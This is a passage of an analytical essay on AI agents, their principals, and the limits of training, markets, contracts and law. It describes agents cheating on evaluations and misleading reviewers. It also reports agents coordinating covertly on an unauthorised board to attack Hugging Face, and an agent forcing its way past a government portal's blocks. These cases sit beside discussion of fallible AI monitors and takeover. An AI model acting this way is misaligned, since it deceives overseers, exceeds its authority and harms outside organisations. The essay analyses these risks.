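The agents were working to raise a score, so they might have learned to game it. Chen and colleagues therefore used three to five tests of each failure, gave no credit unless the model improved on all of them, and disqualified methods that significantly damaged its general abilities. They also kept one test hidden from the agents. The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures improved the model on that hidden test, and most of the gains held up in simulated conversations and on larger models. When the agents worked to improve the model on only one test, the gains did not carry over. Several tests together seem to have been much harder than one to satisfy without a real change in behaviour.

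Twenty-eight human researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150. But running an agent cost about $4 an hour in computing fees, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, some kinds of monitoring are becoming much cheaper.

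Bostrom and Cotra worry mostly about supervising a system that is more capable than its supervisor, and Chen and colleagues tested a mild case of this problem. They had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had raised the early Opus model's score on a simulated audit of the ten failures to 65 percent, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 scored 156 and 158 on an index of general capability, so the experiment can't show whether the method would work across a wide gap.

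The automated researchers were also agents with conflicts of their own. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, but some copied the format of a test they weren't supposed to imitate, and eight tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. None of the methods reported as successful came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the evaluation itself.

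Chen and colleagues limited the experiment to failures that existing tests can measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that much of alignment research involves vaguer tasks, on which neither people nor AI systems can reliably judge the work. Automated researchers could then repeat the same mistake without anyone noticing, leaving a developer confident that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the researchers were trying to deceive her.

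Chen and colleagues accept this limit. They also didn't test whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They expect slower progress on failures that appear only during days of independent work, because each experiment would take much longer. Automated correction therefore helps mainly with faults that developers already know how to recognise. It protects much less against a motive that nobody has thought to test for, or one that appears only when a system has the power to act on it.

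## Whether competition, contracts and law would restrain AI agents

External constraints can limit the harm from a motive that training failed to remove. Many employees who would like to steal don't, because they could lose their jobs, savings or freedom. Armstrong doubted that human institutions could enforce anything against a far more capable AI system. But today's systems are not that capable, and people can already try to restrain them with competition, contracts and law.

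### Incentives, monitoring and punishment

In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt groups these remedies by when they apply: incentives before the agent starts work, monitoring while it works, and enforcement afterwards. Lawyers and economists designed them for people, and Kolt argues that each may fail with AI agents.

Incentives rely on self-interest, as when a company pays its managers partly in shares. An AI agent need not care about money, so a bonus may not change what it does. A developer could train it to care, but that could also give it a reason to embezzle. Kolt cites an objection by Matthew Oliver that such training would create the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to solve.

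Kolt also thinks that incentives often address the wrong fault. A disloyal chief executive knows what shareholders want and does something else, whereas an AI customer service agent may misstate a company's policy because the question is unfamiliar. Better pay would not fix the second problem, which is incompetence. If the agent in the worked example were already doing its best and still succeeded only 40 percent of the time, paying it 25 for success would cost the principal 10 on average and gain her nothing.

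Monitoring is difficult because AI agents work faster and in larger numbers than people can follow, and their actions may look strange even when they are right. Kolt cites Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who argue that it is circular to have humans check systems built to outperform humans. AI monitors can keep up, but they have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch. Kolt grants that AI agents are in some ways easier to observe than people, but even perfect monitoring only detects misconduct, and someone still has to stop it.

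Enforcement includes dismissal, legal penalties and informal sanctions such as a bad reputation. Fines, prison and disgrace can't deter an agent that doesn't value money, freedom or its reputation. A developer could train it to value its freedom, but it would then have a reason to resist being switched off. Dismissal still works if the agent can't resist it, though it may be disruptive where people rely on the agent.

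This is a strong argument against trying to deter an AI agent as if it were a person, but a weaker one that AI agents are harder to control overall, because a developer can still retrain or delete a system. The law can also punish people instead of machines. Even if a fine would not deter an AI agent, it may well deter the company that built it, and Kolt recommends dividing liability among those who design, operate and use AI agents.

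### Competition between copies

Once a developer has trained an AI system, extra copies cost little more than the computing power they run on. A principal who distrusts one copy can therefore have another bid for the job or check the work. As Carlier and Davidson noted, such competition could lower rents, but it restrains the first copy only if the second behaves differently.

Suppose a system fakes its results on 10 percent of tasks. If two copies do this independently, both will fake results on only 1 percent of tasks, so a principal who compares their results will usually notice the faking. If they always fake results on the same tasks, she learns nothing from the second copy. Replacing a dishonest copy with another copy of the same model doesn't help either. She would do better to use a system from a different developer, provided it has different faults.

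Hadfield and Koh describe a similar problem with AI agents that shop on people's behalf. Agents that can easily compare many products may make sellers compete harder. The agents' mistakes will tend to cancel out if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and unbiased. But if the agents all favour the same marketplace, or someone manipulates them all the same way, prices may no longer reflect what people want.

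AI agents may also cooperate at people's expense. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent pricing algorithms kept prices above the competitive level, and they cite evidence of the same effect at German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. One proposed explanation is that the algorithms experiment too little. They stop trying an aggressive move if it happens to go badly, and all settle into cautious behaviour that benefits sellers. If so, the collusion comes from a limitation in how they learn, which more capable algorithms might not have.

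More capable agents could also collude by reading one another's source code. In the game between two monarchs, both rulers deferred to their advisers, although they would have been better off if both had kept control. Two programs playing that game could each follow the rule "keep control if the other program is identical to me, and otherwise defer". Both would keep control, even if they played only once, because if either program changed its rule, the other would defer.

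This kind of commitment could help people whose AI agents negotiate for them, since rivals could make promises that each can check. It could also help two AI contractors keep their prices high. The outcome depends on what the agents are trying to achieve, and two copies of the same AI may have opposing instructions if they work for rival clients.

### When market prices restrain an AI agent

A market can also influence an AI agent through prices, even when no rival could replace it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which firms own computing capacity and give it to AI agents. Each agent uses some of it for productive work and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task, such as passing evaluation tests without producing the software its owner wanted. The owner knows what the agent values but can't control how it uses the capacity. She then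 hires workers, whose labour is worth more when combined with more useful computing.

The agent values its firm's expected profit, but it also values a proxy score that rises as it diverts computing from useful work, though by less for each extra unit. When agents divert more, firms have less useful computing and want fewer workers, so wages fall. Total profits also fall, but each remaining unit of useful computing becomes more valuable because it is scarcer and labour is cheaper. Diverting another unit therefore reduces the firm's profit by more. An agent that puts a low enough weight on the score may divert nothing, even though its objective is misaligned.

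Another effect works in the opposite direction. Diversion anywhere in the economy makes a common loss more likely, an event that destroys part of everyone's output. Pinter cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example of one firm's agents harming others. The loss reduces profits but not the agents' scores. Agents that expect it therefore have less reason to do productive work, so they divert more, which makes the loss even more likely.

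The same economy can then end up in very different states. In one illustration, a common loss destroys 99 percent of output, and agents may divert either 3 percent of capacity or 87 percent, with an unstable state in between. With Pinter's numbers, the chance of a common loss in the first state is about 14 percent, and people can expect to keep 86 percent of what they would have had without diversion. In the second state, the chance is about 99 percent, and people can expect to keep less than 2 percent. The agents have the same objectives and abilities in both states, and differ only in how much diversion they expect from one another.

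In Pinter's model, the economy has only one possible state if the chance of a common loss is fixed. Hanson's belief that competition would keep AI coups tolerable rests on a similar assumption, that the coups would be local and unconnected. The model supports his view if that assumption holds, but gives reason to worry if it doesn't.

Prices restrain the agent in this way only because it already places some value on its owner's profit. An agent that valued only its score would divert everything, regardless of wages. Market discipline can therefore supplement training only if the training has already partly succeeded. The model also leaves out private information, and it represents a bigger AI sector as more computing capacity rather than as agents that can outwit their owners. So it doesn't address Bostrom's or Cotra's concerns about a wide capability gap.

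Pinter considers a single controller that directs the AI agents of many firms, and finds that this joint control can either increase or reduce diversion. The controller takes into account that diversion lowers the wages its firms pay, which encourages diversion, but also that it puts all its firms at greater risk, which discourages it.

In the model, owners may also buy too much AI because each ignores her own small contribution to the common risk. In the version with one industry, under certain conditions, everyone would gain if all owners bought slightly less capacity or moved a little of their spending from capacity to checking their agents' work. In a version with two industries, more AI in one can reduce total diversion, so a general limit on AI could do harm.

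To roughly gauge the size of these effects, Pinter asked four AI models for plausible values and collected twelve sets of answers. The central estimates imply that agents would divert between 1 and 6.6 percent of capacity and that the chance of a common loss would be between 0.1 and 1.3 percent. Pinter calls this exploratory, and AI models' opinions about how often AI agents cheat are weak evidence. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, and in two of them the chance of a common loss was about 68 and 83 percent.

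### Contracts and property for AI systems

If AI agents are hard to deter because they have nothing to lose, people could give them something to lose. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed letting AI systems own property and make contracts that courts would enforce, so that they gain more by cooperating with people than by fighting them. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI, defends a similar idea with the example of an AI system of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it can earn money and buy or make paperclips openly, it has little reason to steal and risk being shut down.

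Barnett thinks that most misaligned systems would have goals they could pursue more successfully through trade than by stealing. He accepts that a system that valued stealing for its own sake would still steal.

Like the deposit in the worked example, legal rights would give an agent something to lose. Suppose lawful trade is worth 100 to an AI system with legal rights, but only 10 to one without them. Either system could instead try to seize what it wants, which is worth 300 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Seizure is worth more on average than trade to the system without rights if its chance of success is above one in 30, but to the system with rights only if that chance is above one in three.

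Legal rights could therefore prevent many conflicts with AI systems that have a modest chance of winning. But a system with an even chance of success expects 150 from seizure, so it will ignore the law whether or not it has rights. This is the main objection to the proposal. One of Barnett's critics argued that a selfish system would obey only the laws it couldn't profitably break, and that some very harmful crimes might be profitable and easy to hide. The critic also doubted that bargaining would help, because a system strong enough to threaten people could demand payment for leaving them alone and come back later to demand more.

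Barnett replied that people will control most of the physical world for some time and could retaliate against such a system. He expects people to be less of an obstacle later, so AI systems will have less reason to harm them. He also suggested that these systems might develop a norm of protecting the weak, because more capable systems could overtake them too. The first reply is convincing for present systems. The others are more speculative, since people who pose no threat might still own land or energy that AI systems want.

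Rights may also increase an AI agent's chance of winning a conflict with humans. An agent that can own property can save its earnings and spend them on computing power, allies or lawyers. A legal limit on its wealth would reduce this danger, but the agent would then have less to lose from a conflict.

AI agents may use the law before anyone gives them rights. In an example from Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), a start-up founder leaves market research, product design and fundraising to AI agents. One agent might buy data under a contract and sue if the seller didn't deliver. Another might break the law by exaggerating the company's prospects. Such agents are not legal persons, and it may be difficult to hold the founder responsible for what they do.

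Kolt also expects AI agents to help write, interpret and enforce the law. A contract restrains an agent because someone else decides whether the agent has kept to it. If AI systems take over much of the work of courts and regulators, the law will restrain other AI agents only as well as those systems do that work.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and intended each agent to work alone. According to Harsh Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

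The attack grew out of the agents' attempts to cheat on the test. Many had concluded that their tasks were impossible, so they looked for ways to make the automated scorer accept a false solution. Ben Bernstein, a security adviser quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, thinks the incident began because researchers had set roughly 200 impossible tasks.

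Employees also fake results when a manager sets targets they can't meet. If honest work has no chance of success, no bonus for success can make it worthwhile. OpenAI could perhaps reward an agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, though this might lead it to give up on tasks that are merely hard.

The scale of the cooperation was much less like anything among employees. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), they found agents pursuing goals together that none could have achieved alone. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often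 passed parts on to others. Kolt explains that under the common law, a human agent can usually appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency.

Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes one that wrote "We should obey collective", hesitated, and then tried an experiment that would make it fail its own task.

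None of the agents seems to have alerted anyone. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an anonymous guide that draws on METR's findings, reports that at least 20 agents questioned whether they should take part and three considered warning people, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried to. Human conspiracies also depend on silence, but if each of 700 people had an independent 1 percent chance of informing on the others, the chance that all of them would keep quiet would be less than one in 1,000. Agents with similar dispositions are not independent in this way, so if one is likely to keep quiet, the rest probably are too.

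The incident is the best evidence so far that AI agents may cooperate in large numbers without permission. But the conditions favoured cooperation, because the agents came from one developer, faced similar tests and were not competing with one another. They might have cooperated much less if they had worked for rival clients.

OpenAI had some warning. Its agents had left notes for one another during training in May, and in early July it took the system they had compromised offline and rebuilt it. Within days the agents had found another way to communicate. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI, the principal in this case, worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

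METR's investigators then had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident they would have caught it if it had. This is the difficulty with AI monitors that Kolt described. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, had no strong reason to think the model would sabotage the inquiry, but didn't expect this to remain true of future models.

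Another investigator was Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the story of the eight-year-old heir. She wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". It involved several things a takeover would need, including coordination among many agents and attempts to deceive the people testing them. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and they didn't have to hold on to power after people noticed them. Bostrom's argument is about agents that could keep power even then, and the incident provides much less evidence about those.

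### The Medicare breach and who pays

In June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model searching for answers during an evaluation accessed non-public statistics on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal repeatedly blocked the agent, which kept looking until it found a way in (bzh.life, *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*). The portal held aggregate figures and no patient records.

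An overzealous employee might do something similar to finish a piece of research. The agent doesn't fit neatly into either of Kolt's categories, incompetence and disloyalty. It was competent enough to get in and was apparently trying to do its job, but it gave too little weight to a refusal that most employees would have respected. If agents reliably behave this way, that counts as a conflict of interest under the modest definition used earlier, even if they have no interests of their own.

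OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach was a separate problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the agent accessed the data on 18 June and that OpenAI learned of this in August. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing a publicly listed address. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found delays within the Australian government too.

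At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company should have told those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. For several weeks, the company, and not only its AI system, had information that others lacked. Better training of the AI would not have fixed that, but a legal duty to report incidents might, and OpenAI said it would welcome one.

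It is less clear who is legally responsible for what the agent did. Kolt notes that an authoritative summary of American agency law treats computer programs, at least for now, as instruments of the people who use them. This may be better for victims than treating AI systems as legal agents. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who points out that a principal is not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority. If AI systems were legal agents, one that ignored its instructions could therefore leave the victim with nobody to sue. At the time of the hearing, the Australian government was still considering whether the breach had broken any laws.

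Even a clear liability rule works only if incidents are discovered. Suppose an incident would cost outsiders 100, and precautions that cost a company 5 would reduce its chance of causing one from 10 percent to 2 percent. If the company always has to pay for the harm, the precautions save it 8 on average, so it takes them. If only half of all incidents are discovered, the precautions save it 4 on average, which is less than they cost, so it does better to skip them. Doubling the penalty would restore the incentive, but only if the company could afford to pay 200. The law would also have to punish concealment more severely than the incident itself, or companies would have a reason to hide incidents.

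Publicity has had some effect even without a court judgment. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents and is spending over $500,000 a day reviewing past activity. Kwon said the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to alignment had risen substantially, to a low double-digit percentage. Customers could add to the pressure by moving to a rival, but Anthropic's agents have also broken into other organisations' systems, so switching may not solve the problem.

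Liability is least useful against the disasters that worry Bostrom and Yudkowsky most. A company can't pay more than it owns, so once damages exceed that amount, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. A government could require insurance or a deposit in advance, but if a disaster would leave no functioning courts to award damages, the government would have to prevent it rather than rely on liability.
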